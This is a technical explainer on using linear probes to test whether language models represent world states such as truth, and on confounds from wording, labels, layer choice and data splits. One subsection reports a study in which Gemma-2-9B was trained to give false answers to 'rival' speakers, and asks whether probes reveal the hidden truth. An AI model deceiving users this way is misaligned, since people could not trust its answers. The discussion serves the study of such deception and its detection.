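# Linear probes as evidence of world-state representations, and the confounds of prompt format and layer depth

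## What a linear probe measures inside a language model

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a neural network's input using only the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. With large language models, the property is often a *world state*, meaning a fact about a real, described or simulated situation that someone can label without consulting the model, such as whether a file is locked or whether a sentence about geography is true. If the probe predicts the label well on examples outside its training data, the state is *decodable* from the activations. Researchers often go further and conclude that the model represents the state. Whether a result supports that conclusion depends largely on what else in the prompts varied with the label.

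Researchers have often used probes to study whether a model represents the truth of simple sentences. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They used 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half naming a wrong country, with 1,116 for training and the other 478 for testing. From layer 4 of the model's 32 layers onwards, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly. They then applied the same probes to negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10, the probes scored almost all the true ones as false and almost all the false ones as true.

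At layer 4, the probe must have detected something about the pairing of city and country, because neither name alone predicts whether a sentence is true. The sentences come from Marks and Tegmark (2023). *The Geometry of Truth* pairs every city once with its own country and once with a wrong one, and draws the wrong countries in proportion to their frequency in the true sentences. Each city therefore appears once under each label, and a sentence that ends in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other.

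The probe could be detecting truth, or it could be detecting what Marks and Tegmark call "close association", the fact that Paris and France go together. The two always agree in affirmative sentences, so only other kinds of sentences can distinguish them. Negated sentences do this because a sentence like "Paris is not in France" joins two close associates but is false. The reversed scores are consistent with association but not with truth. The probe could also be detecting likelihood, a related feature. The log probability that another model, LLaMA-2-70B, assigns to a sentence correlates with its truth at 0.85 in the affirmative set and at −0.63 in the negated set. A feature like association or likelihood, which varies with the label and lets a probe succeed without the state, is a *confound*.

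### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. For every token there is one running vector, the *residual stream*, which each layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

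h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term comes from a small network inside the layer that transforms each token's vector separately. The vector at any depth is thus the original embedding plus everything earlier layers added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. In Llama-3.1-8B the vector has 4,096 coordinates.

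A probe takes one such vector as its input, so the experimenter has to choose a layer and a token. Poulis and colleagues chose the last token, which in their sentences is always the full stop. Attention in these models draws only on earlier tokens, so only the last position can draw on the whole sentence. The full stop is also useful because its vector before the first layer is just the embedding of a full stop, which is the same in every sentence, so no probe could beat chance on it. Anything a probe finds there in later layers must have arrived through attention. But that may be only the identity of the city or the presence of "not", which can reach the full stop well before the model has computed anything like a truth value.

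Marks and Tegmark chose which token position to probe by experiment. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt that ended with a true statement about Toronto, saved the activations, and copied them one at a time into a run with a false statement about Chicago. At some layers, copying the activations at the end of the statement and its full stop pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE", so they probed there. When they used the last word instead of the full stop, the activations sometimes grouped by the word itself, with sentences ending in "China" together whether true or false. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the full stop carried information about truth for the city sentences but not for sentences about Spanish vocabulary, so a position that suits one dataset may not suit another.

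For question answering, the last token of the prompt is a natural place to probe. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) probed there in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* because the final layer's vector at that position determines the first token of the answer.

### How a probe scores an activation

The most common linear probe is logistic regression. It computes

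p(y=1|h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight per coordinate, and b shifts the threshold. Training adjusts w and b until the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels in the training set. When the labels are true and false, w gives the *truth direction*, the direction in activation space along which the probe separates true from false. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation first and leave out b.

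A difference-of-means probe uses the direction θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the true and false statements, so it needs no such fitting. After centring, the score of a new activation h is θ·h, and a sigmoid turns this score into a probability.

θ and w can point in different directions. In a made-up example with two coordinates, truth moves an activation one unit to the right and falsehood moves it one unit to the left. An unrelated feature, such as city size, moves it diagonally, by the same amount in both coordinates. If three true and three false statements have averages of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), then θ = (2, 0). Logistic regression trained for a long time on perfectly separable data approaches the direction with the widest gap between the groups, here (1, −1). This example uses w = (2, −2) and b = 0.

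| Activation | Label | Logistic score w·h | Difference-of-means score θ·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | true | 2 | −2 |
| (1, 0) | true | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 2) | true | 2 | 6 |
| (−3, −2) | false | −2 | −6 |
| (−1, 0) | false | −2 | −2 |
| (1, 2) | false | −2 | 2 |
| (1.5, 2.5), new | false | −2 | 3 |

The logistic probe correctly gives the new statement a low probability of being true, 0.12. The difference-of-means probe gives it 0.95 because the statement is about a large city. Yet truth in this example varies along the difference-of-means direction, θ. The logistic probe's direction, w, is tilted away from θ to cancel the effect of city size. Marks and Tegmark use this argument in favour of difference-of-means. When the test data resemble the training data, they also correct θ with the inverse of the covariance matrix, which removes much of the interference.

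On their larger models, the two methods classified about equally well, but adding the difference-of-means direction to the model's activations changed its true-or-false answers more than adding the other direction did in seven of eight conditions. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) later reported the highest accuracy for logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, reasonable accuracy for difference-of-means, and weaker results for small neural networks used as probes.

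### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold, normally a probability of 0.5. The logistic probe correctly classifies all six training activations in the table, and the difference-of-means probe four of them.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The six activations form nine pairs, each with one true and one false statement. The difference-of-means probe ranks six pairs correctly, ties on two and gets one wrong, so its AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

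An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and an AUROC of 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. Poulis and colleagues report an AUROC near 0 on the negated sentences, so the same probe with its sign flipped would classify them almost perfectly. The activations at those layers therefore do distinguish true negated sentences from false ones, but in the opposite direction to the probe's.

Accuracy can hide this sort of structure. If the word "not" raised every negated sentence's score far above the threshold, the probe would classify all of them as true. Its accuracy on a balanced set of negated sentences would then be 50%, even if it scored every true one above every false one.

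### Decodable, encoded, used

Discussions of probe results often conflate three claims. The weakest is that the state can be decoded from the activations. A stronger claim is that the activations encode the state itself rather than something correlated with it. The strongest is that the model uses this information to produce its output. Held-out accuracy supports only the first claim, and only for the layer, token position, probe type and kind of sentence tested.

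*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), which audits a system that infers the intent of drones, gives the distinctions a formal shape. A representation encodes a state M if the mutual information between them (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) exceeds some small threshold. Decodability is relative to a family of readouts and a tolerated error, so a nonlinear probe may succeed where every linear one fails. The system uses M if forcing M to a different value changes the distribution of its outputs:

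P(output | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(output | do(M = m₂))

Mutual information is a lenient standard for encoding. In affirmative sentences, association carries the same information as truth, so activations that carried only association would meet that standard. Most readers take a stricter claim from a probing paper, and supporting it requires data in which truth and association differ.

Decodability and use differ partly because of the architecture. Information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, so a probe can pick up what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found such cases in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but swapping those vectors between images no longer affected the prediction.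 In the middle layers, swapping the vectors did change predictions, although probes recovered little about the count. A low probe score is therefore poor evidence that a vector plays no part in the prediction.

Language models show a similar gap between what can be decoded and what affects behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether linear maps could recover a concept's parent category in four models. Two Llama models did fairly well on recovery and a causal test. In Qwen3 14B, recovery was often reasonable, but the directions had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to a parallel in human vision, where visual category can be decoded across much of the visual system but only some of those representations predict how people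 categorise.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that labels statements true or false with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model "is determining the truth of a statement" in its early to middle processing. The 94% accuracy shows that a linear classifier can recover the labels at that layer, but it does not establish whether the model determines truth there or acts on it.

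### Where probing came from

Belinkov (2021) traces the method to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors, in a critical survey titled *Probing Classifiers*. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in their work on image classifiers, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained a many-class version of the logistic probe at every layer to predict what the image showed. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

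Alain and Bengio argued that a linear probe measures how conveniently a layer arranges information, and that this arrangement improves with depth even though processing cannot add information about the image. Because the probe is meant to measure arrangement, it matters that it is linear. *Use and usability* (2026) notes that a complicated enough decoder could recover an object's identity from the retina, and one would then have to say that the retina represents objects.

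Alain and Bengio also found that probe error dropped from 8% to 2% through the layers of a small digit-recognition network with random, untrained weights. A good probe score therefore does not show that training built the representation.

Belinkov's first reservation is that a probe's score is hard to interpret without comparisons. Whether 87.8 is high depends on the score from always guessing the most common label, the same probe's score on a randomised copy of the model, and the score of a dedicated system. The survey also discusses selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task with random labels. Researchers also disagree about which classifier to use. Some prefer simple probes because a powerful one may learn the task by itself, while others prefer the most powerful probe because it gives the best estimate of the information present. *Model Internals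 Speak Volumes* (2026) still finds no consensus and reports both kinds.

Belinkov found conflicting evidence on whether language models use the properties that probes decode. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, which improved its performance on sentences that test subject–verb agreement. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues found that removing properties that probes decoded well did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much. Belinkov also warned that few studies had examined how the choice of dataset affects results, and that a probe can find only properties that someone has labeled.

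### Rival explanations for a high score

A probe's high accuracy may come from its own capacity. A probe with 4,096 weights and 1,116 training sentences can fit almost any assignment of labels to those sentences, so its training accuracy is very little evidence about the model. Testing the probe on held-out sentences shows whether it has memorised the training labels, provided those sentences are really new.

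If sentences about the same entity appear in both the training and test sets, information about the test labels leaks through the split. In the cities data, a random split puts many cities in both sets but with opposite labels, so a probe that had memorised each city's label would do badly on them. If all the sentences about one file or room share a label, a random split would reward memorising.

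Wording is a confound in the Paris case because the probe can succeed by detecting a relation between two words in the sentence. Prompt format, meaning the layout and fixed wording around the content, can also be a confound. If the true statements came from multiple-choice questions and the false ones from plain prose, a probe could score perfectly by detecting the answer options.

Probing 32 layers and reporting the best test score overstates the result, because some of the differences between layers are due to chance. Probes that score equally well at different layers may also be detecting different information. Poulis and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences both at layer 4 and in the middle layers, but they classified the negated sentences correctly only in the middle layers.

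## Choosing the state to decode and labelling it

Before training a probe, an experimenter has to decide what the labels record. In the cities data, they record facts about the real world. Labels can also record what is true in a situation the prompt describes. For example, "Paris is in Germany" is true in a story that moves Paris to Germany, even though it is false in the real world. If a prompt sets up a game or a planning problem with rules, the labels can record whether a particular next action is valid. They can also record what the model would answer, which the experimenter can find out only by running it.

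Different labels for a state often agree, and if they agree on every training example, the probe is trained equally to predict each of them.

### How labels come apart

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a small game in which several labels differ. Each prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1. A speaker then claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the value, and assigns a letter to each answer, such as K for 1 and L for 0. The game rewards a true answer to an ally and a false answer to a rival. If the flag is 1, the labels are as follows:

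| What the label records | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| The flag's value | 1 | 1 |
| The answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| The letter for that answer | K | L |
| The model's actual answer | depends on the model | depends on the model |

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, on this game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its answers. The trained model gave rivals the false value on every test trial. A logistic probe fitted only on ally trials, with the flag's value as its label, had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. On ally trials, the flag's value and the prescribed answer are the same number, so the probe's training labels match both. As a detector of the prescribed answer, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.994 on rival trials, because swapping the two classes turns an AUROC of a into 1 −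 a. The low AUROC therefore does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

Jayabahu calls this complete overlap "perfect aliasing". A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, where the two labels differ, ranked the flag's value perfectly, so the value was still decodable. But this probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

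The overlap also makes it unclear which label a probe will follow on new prompts. In one Llama-3.1-8B run and one Mistral-7B run, similar training produced models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag's value. Their answers to rivals were false about half the time, and the ally-only probes mostly ranked prompts correctly by the flag's value, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. A false-answer rate near 50% could also come from guessing, so Jayabahu recommends splitting the model's answers by the true value.

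In this game the prompt states the flag's value, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of one digit. When the model had to infer the value, even the probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16. To show that a model works out the situation a prompt describes, an experimenter therefore needs to probe states that the prompt implies but does not state.

Labels based on the model's own answers need a different precaution. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a model's free-form answer is correct. It balances the examples so that features of the answer alone carry no information about the label. Otherwise a probe might succeed by detecting something like answer length, a confound noted in earlier studies. Such a probe can help predict errors, but its label only marks whether the answer is correct,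 and a model can encode a fact correctly and still answer wrongly.

### Labels from a simulator

A program can compute every label exactly in a simulated world, which is partly why so much work on world states has used board games such as Othello. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) instead uses two standard planning problems. In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table until they form a target stack. In the paper's simplified version of Logistics, an aeroplane carries packages between locations.

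A set of *predicates*, statements that are each true or false, defines the state. One predicate might be that block 1 is on block 2, and another that the arm is empty. With five blocks, there are up to 36 predicates. Each action has preconditions. For example, the arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and no other block is on top of that block. Emami and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that had learned to write plans also tracked which predicates were true and which actions were valid.

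They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, meaning that they trained it further, on texts that gave a goal, an initial state and a sequence of valid actions. Most of these texts did not describe the states in between. The plans came from three sources:

- optimal plans from conventional planning software
- random walks, which choose any valid action at each step and take the final state as the goal
- random walks that never return to a state they have already visited

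For each problem, the three training sets were the same size, about 22,000 plans for Blocksworld and 16,000 for Logistics. On 166 new test problems of the same size as those in training, the planners reached the goal with a valid plan about 99% of the time.

To obtain examples for the probes, Emami and colleagues had a planner generate a complete plan for each test problem. They took the plans in which every action was valid and cut each one off at a random step. They then listed every possible next action, valid or not. For example, if the arm has just picked up block A, the possible actions include putting A down, which is valid, and picking up B, which is not. They appended each action to its own copy of the partial plan, ran the planner on the copies, and averaged the activations over the tokens of the appended action.

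At each layer they trained one logistic probe for action validity, and one for each predicate to predict whether it would hold after the action. They split the examples at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Because invalid actions often made up more than 90% of the labels, they reported the F1 score instead of accuracy:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of real positives that it finds. The only baseline they mention is a probe that always predicts the majority label, "invalid", which has an F1 of zero.

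In both problems and with all three sources of plans, the F1 for action validity rose to about 1.0 by the middle layers and stayed there. The random walks without repeated states gave the most consistent results across training runs. Some planners also learned from texts that listed the full state after every action, but this made no significant difference to the validity probes.

In the planners trained on ordinary random walks, some predicates were much easier to decode than others. In Blocksworld, the probe predicted perfectly whether the arm was empty, and most other predicates were decodable too, except whether one particular block was on another. In Logistics, scores were lowest for whether a particular package was at a particular location. Predicates that relate two varying objects were thus the hardest to decode, and Emami and colleagues describe the planners as having only partially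 recovered the world model.

Part of this pattern may come from using F1 as the metric. A probe that always predicts "true" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of true labels. Its F1 is 0.67 when half the labels are true, but 0.18 when a tenth are. Emami and colleagues note that the labels for the empty arm were roughly balanced and suggest that this balance could explain the trend.

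The perfect score for the empty arm is also weaker evidence than it looks. In Blocksworld, the arm is always empty after putting down or stacking a block and always full after picking up or unstacking one. The probe reads activations at the tokens that name the action, so it could score perfectly by recognising the name, without any record of earlier steps. Action names also help the probe predict validity, since one pick-up can never directly follow another. But you can't tell from the names whether a particular block is free, so a near-perfect validity score requires more information than they provide.

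Whether an action is valid is a different label from whether the planner would choose it, because a planner chooses one next action when several may be valid. Emami and colleagues tested how the planners themselves ranked actions by measuring how often they gave every valid action a higher average token log probability than every invalid one. The table covers the planners trained without intermediate states.

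| Training plans | Ranked all valid actions first, Blocksworld | Ranked all valid actions first, Logistics | Reached the goal with six blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 36% | 33% | 53% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 4% | 59% |

The planners trained on optimal plans gave almost no probability to valid actions other than the one they chose, yet the probes still distinguished those actions from invalid ones. The last column shows results on problems with more blocks than any training plan contained. The action-validity probes stayed accurate on problems with six to ten blocks, even in the planner that no longer reached a single goal. Whether a label could be decoded was therefore a poor guide to how well a planner would plan. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the planners used the information.

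They attribute the linear encoding of validity to fine-tuning but report no probes on Gemma-2-9B before fine-tuning, so probes on the original model might have scored similarly.

### Curated statements about the real world

Experimenters can't use a simulator to label statements about geography or vocabulary, so they have to rely on a reference work and hope that the model has learned the same facts. Marks and Tegmark reduced this problem by choosing easy facts, and much later work on truth directions has started from their datasets and probes.

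Marks and Tegmark defined truth as the factual correctness of a declarative sentence. Their definition excludes correct answers to questions, honesty about opinions and obedience to instructions. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies "Paris is in Egypt", the model has complied, but the sentence is false. Each of their curated datasets uses one template and one topic, so its sentences differ little except in the facts they state.

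They kept only cities that had more than 500,000 inhabitants and a name no other city on the list shared. They excluded city-states and used only widely recognised countries. For sentences such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through the list by hand and deleted words with several good translations. Two further datasets each contain 1,980 sentences comparing numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine.

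The number sentences show why a single template can be a problem. Sentences of the form "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" are true exactly when the first number is larger, so a probe could classify them by detecting the order of the numbers without detecting truth. "Smaller than" sentences are true when the first number is smaller. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two datasets separated true from false along opposite directions, as a feature for numerical order would produce. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated along a common direction.

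Training on both datasets together removes the coincidence, and it improved the probes' accuracy on other topics. With the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish vocabulary sentences correctly. Numerical order cannot explain that, because the vocabulary sentences contain no numbers to compare. Adding negated sentences about cities to the training data also improved accuracy, mostly on other negated sentences.

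Marks and Tegmark also built compound statements from two city sentences joined by "and". They made each part true with probability 1/√2, independently of the other, so that the whole is true half the time. This balances the labels, but a probe that detected only whether the first part was true would still be 79% accurate. It would be right whenever that part was false, and about 71% of the time when it was true. A score in the seventies on these sentences therefore doesn't show that the model has combined the two parts.

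### Truth and probable text

Marks and Tegmark tested whether their truth probes scored well merely because they detected probable text. They made a dataset called *likely* from 10,000 passages of nonfactual text, each ending with either the token that LLaMA-13B ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. If detecting probable text were enough, probes trained on this dataset should have worked about as well as the truth probes.

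The probability probes did badly overall. They were accurate on the affirmative Spanish sentences, where truth and log probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. The correlation is −0.89 for the negated Spanish sentences. This is good evidence that probability alone does not explain the truth probes' success, but weaker evidence that the truth probes ignore probability, since a probe can combine truth and probability.

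However, when Marks and Tegmark added the difference-of-means direction from *likely* to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false Spanish sentences, the model's answers moved 70% of the way to its answers for true ones. The direction from the cities data moved them 77% of the way. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this result, though they point to the close link between probability and truth in those sentences.

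*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) used the *likely* dataset to train difference-of-means probes on Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on true and false statements. Probes on what the paper calls centroids transferred better than probes on ordinary activations, and it takes this to confirm that centroids capture the act of producing a true statement. But the training labels recorded only whether the last token was probable, so the good transfer could come from the correlation between probability and truth, at least on affirmative sentences.

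Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial facts, so their data cannot separate "true" from "widely believed". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses false statements that people of an earlier era believed. A probe that separated these from statements that were false even by that era's standards had a direction almost at right angles to the truth direction. This is some evidence that the truth direction is not a general measure of what people believe, although a model may encode past beliefs differently from current ones. The paper also warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

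A model could plausibly learn to represent truth itself because doing so can help it predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so the truth of earlier statements helped to predict the next one. The network first memorised individual facts and only later began to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. The paper also reports a pattern consistent with this in pretrained language models, but the toy model shows only one way such an encoding could arise and cannot establish that a particular probe has found one.

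### Statements that are neither true nor false

True/false labels become a problem when a dataset includes obscure facts, which the model may never have learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The sentence is false, since Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for either label. Training a probe on the label "false" then fits it to the experimenter's knowledge, which the model may not have.

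Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose three classes, defined by the support that a model's knowledge K gives to a statement φ and to its negation ¬φ. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad initially used one threshold ζ, greater than 0.5:

- true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ζ
- neither if both probabilities are below ζ

An ordinary truth probe has no output for the third class. A score of 0.5 might mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, that the probe has had too little training, that the text has no truth value, as with a request to pass the salt, or that the text stops too early, as with "Boston is in". The probe may also give a confident score instead of 0.5, as a difference-of-means probe did for statements about invented places such as "Yabury is located in the Southern Zbemaku".

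In a larger test, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad assembled true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, each in affirmative and negated form. They added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", because no model could have learned whether they were true. They compared probes on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. To make the comparison fair to the two-class probes, they used conformal prediction, which returns every label that remains plausible at a chosen error rate. A statement counted as "neither" unless the method returned exactly one label.

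The two-class probes still often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. Probes trained on all three classes ("true", "false" and "neither") did much better. One was a standard linear classifier that read only the last token. Another, the paper's own method, sAwMIL, trains a separate direction for each class and searches for the tokens that carry the relevant information. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", that would be "Latvia", because the words before it don't determine whether the sentence is true. The two methods performed about equally well on the last token, which suggests that much of the gain there came from the third label. sAwMIL transferred better to other topics.

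The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low score for truth does not necessarily mean a high score for falsehood. This matters when researchers label every statement not known to be true as false, because the resulting class mixes statements the model can contradict with statements about which it has learned nothing.

Invented names are an imperfect substitute for facts a model hasn't learned. A probe for "neither" may detect that a name is unfamiliar, but a model can have learned a lot about both Bissau and Congo without having learned how they are related. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the statements with invented names need further validation, and suggest using facts that became available only after a model was trained.

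### Relabelling the unclear cases

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measured how much relabelling such statements changes a probe. They used the same three topics and added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Their baseline probe separated true statements from everything else. They then moved one group of statements into the "true" class, retrained the probe on the same activations and counted how many of its predictions changed.

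In the November 2025 version of the study of 16 models, moving the invented statements changed 4.8% of predictions for cities, 12.2% for medicines and 40.6% for word meanings. Most of the changes for word meanings were from "true" to "not true", and the new direction was often nearly at right angles to the old one. Moving the fictional statements changed about 1% of predictions for cities and medicines, and fewer than 10% for word meanings.

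The positions of the activations explain much of the difference. Invented statements lay close to the true ones, while fictional statements formed a separate cluster. A linear probe can include a distant cluster with little change in direction, but its direction has to change sharply to include points that lie among those it must exclude. True and false statements about word meanings were also much closer together than true and false statements about cities.

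The number of relabelled statements may also matter. The dataset has about 3,500 invented word meanings and 2,500 true ones, so the invented ones made up most of the "true" class after relabelling. But the number of statements cannot be the whole explanation, because the medical data have about 1,000 invented statements and 800 fictional ones, and relabelling the invented ones changed roughly nine times as many predictions.

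Dies and colleagues read these shifts as weaknesses in how the models represent truth. Since neither the models nor their activations changed, the results show more directly how strongly a probe depends on its labels. Few experimenters would deliberately label invented statements as true, but a dataset of obscure facts can have a similar effect, because true statements about things a model has never encountered are, for that model, much like the one about Staakess.

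## Fitting the probe and testing it on shuffled labels

With the labels in place, the experimenter can fit the probe. On a large language model's activations, the fit will usually look perfect even if the labels came from coin flips. For activations with d coordinates, a logistic probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers, counting b. To separate n training examples, it is enough to solve n equations of the form

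w·h_i + b = y_i

where y_i is +1 for one label and −1 for the other. Suppose that n is at most d + 1 and that the activations are in *general position*, which here means that none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. The equations then have a solution for every possible labelling. In two dimensions, a straight line can separate any three points that aren't in a row, however one labels them. Four points can defeat it, since no line has two opposite corners of a square on one side and the other two corners on the other.

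In Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096, so a probe can fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples in general position, far more than the 1,116 training sentences of Poulis and colleagues. Even with twice that many examples, 2(d + 1) = 8,194, a probe can still separate exactly half of all labellings if the points are in general position, by a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965.

### Limiting the probe

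On separable data, plain logistic regression never settles. Doubling w makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the training loss, so the weights grow until the software stops. The usual remedy is *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, minimise

J = −(1/n) Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + (α/2)‖w‖²

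where p_i is the probe's probability for example i and α sets the strength of the penalty. They try eight values of α, from 0.0001 to 1,000. They also rescale every coordinate by its mean and standard deviation in the training set, so that the penalty treats all coordinates alike.

Another option is to shorten the vectors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) joins the activations of three tokens into a vector of 10,752 numbers and keeps only the 128 directions in which these vectors vary most. A linear probe on 128 coordinates can't fit arbitrary labels on the study's 2,000 examples. But at layer 22 the 128 directions held only 52.7% of the variance, and the probe would miss a state that the model encodes along one of the discarded directions.

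A penalised probe can still overfit, so it also needs to be tested on held-out examples. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, had only 100 prompts, each represented by 8,192 coordinates. The labels recorded whether Llama-3.3-70B would respond to a prompt with a clarifying question, which it did for 42 of them. Jalal-Kamali used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the examples into five parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other four. The penalty was chosen by a second cross-validation within the training parts, so the examples used to score a probe had no influence on its settings.

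### Keeping near-copies together

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, documents a split in which the held-out examples weren't really new. The training data came from NQ-Swap, a dataset with two versions of each question, one with a passage that agrees with the known answer and one with a passage that conflicts with it. A random split by row often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, so the test row was nearly a copy of a training row but had the opposite label. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, held-out accuracy was 0.244, far below chance. It rose to 0.56 when Yen kept both versions of each question on the same side of the split.

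An accuracy of 0.244 at least shows that something has gone wrong. When near-copies share a label, the leak raises the score instead. The random split in Emami and colleagues' study of planners may have raised scores this way, because copies of one partial plan could end up in both the training and test sets, and most predicates have the same value whichever action comes next.

How to split the data depends on what the probe is supposed to generalise to. The experimenter has to keep all examples about one entity on the same side of the split to show that the probe works on new files or cities, and hold out whole templates to show that it works on new wordings. A test on familiar templates shows only that the probe can handle new content in wording it was trained on. Mehrafarin and Konstas split by question because they probed every token of a model's written reasoning, and activations within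 one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. Their 1.77 million activations per layer from Llama 3.1 8B came from only 9,120 questions, and the number of questions is the better guide to how much independent evidence they had.

Yen also found a tokenisation error that could make a probe fail. Chat models expect a special marker at the start of the text, and the template that formats a conversation already inserts it. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, tokenising the formatted text in the usual way added a second marker. With the duplicate, the probe had an AUROC of 0.534, about chance. Removing it changed both the AUROC and the layer that the selection procedure picked. Yen does not interpret the corrected result because he ran no random baselines for that model, but the chance-level score clearly could not be taken as a finding about Mistral.

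### Choosing the layer

Picking the layer with the best test score can add several points to the reported accuracy by chance. If 32 layers contained nothing about the state and a probe at each guessed independently on 478 balanced test sentences, the best of the 32 would average about 54.7%. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but it grows as the test set shrinks.

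Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, avoid this by choosing the layer using only the training data, with the same procedure that Mehrafarin and Konstas use to choose the penalty. With five folds, they set one aside, train the candidates on three of the other four and score them on the fourth, repeating until each of the four has been used for scoring once. They refit the best candidate on all four and only then score it on the fold they set aside.

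This gives a fair estimate for new examples of the same kind, but the chosen layer may still be a poor one for a different dataset. Yen tested whether the NQ-Swap probe would transfer to a task in which the model split a biography into separate claims. The biographies contained a deliberately altered year, and the model sometimes restored the true one from memory. Averaged over 20 splits, accuracy on held-out NQ-Swap questions was higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at layer 28 (0.82). But the probe's AUROC for telling restored years from copied ones was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28.

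### The shuffled-label control

Even with a clean split, a held-out score needs something to be compared with. The *shuffled-label control* shows what the same procedure would score if the activations had no relation to the labels:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels, including the choice of penalty and layer, and record the held-out score.
2. Reassign the labels at random among the examples and leave the activations as they are. The number of examples with each label stays the same.
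3. Run the whole procedure again and record the new held-out score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with K different shuffles.
5. Compute the permutation p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

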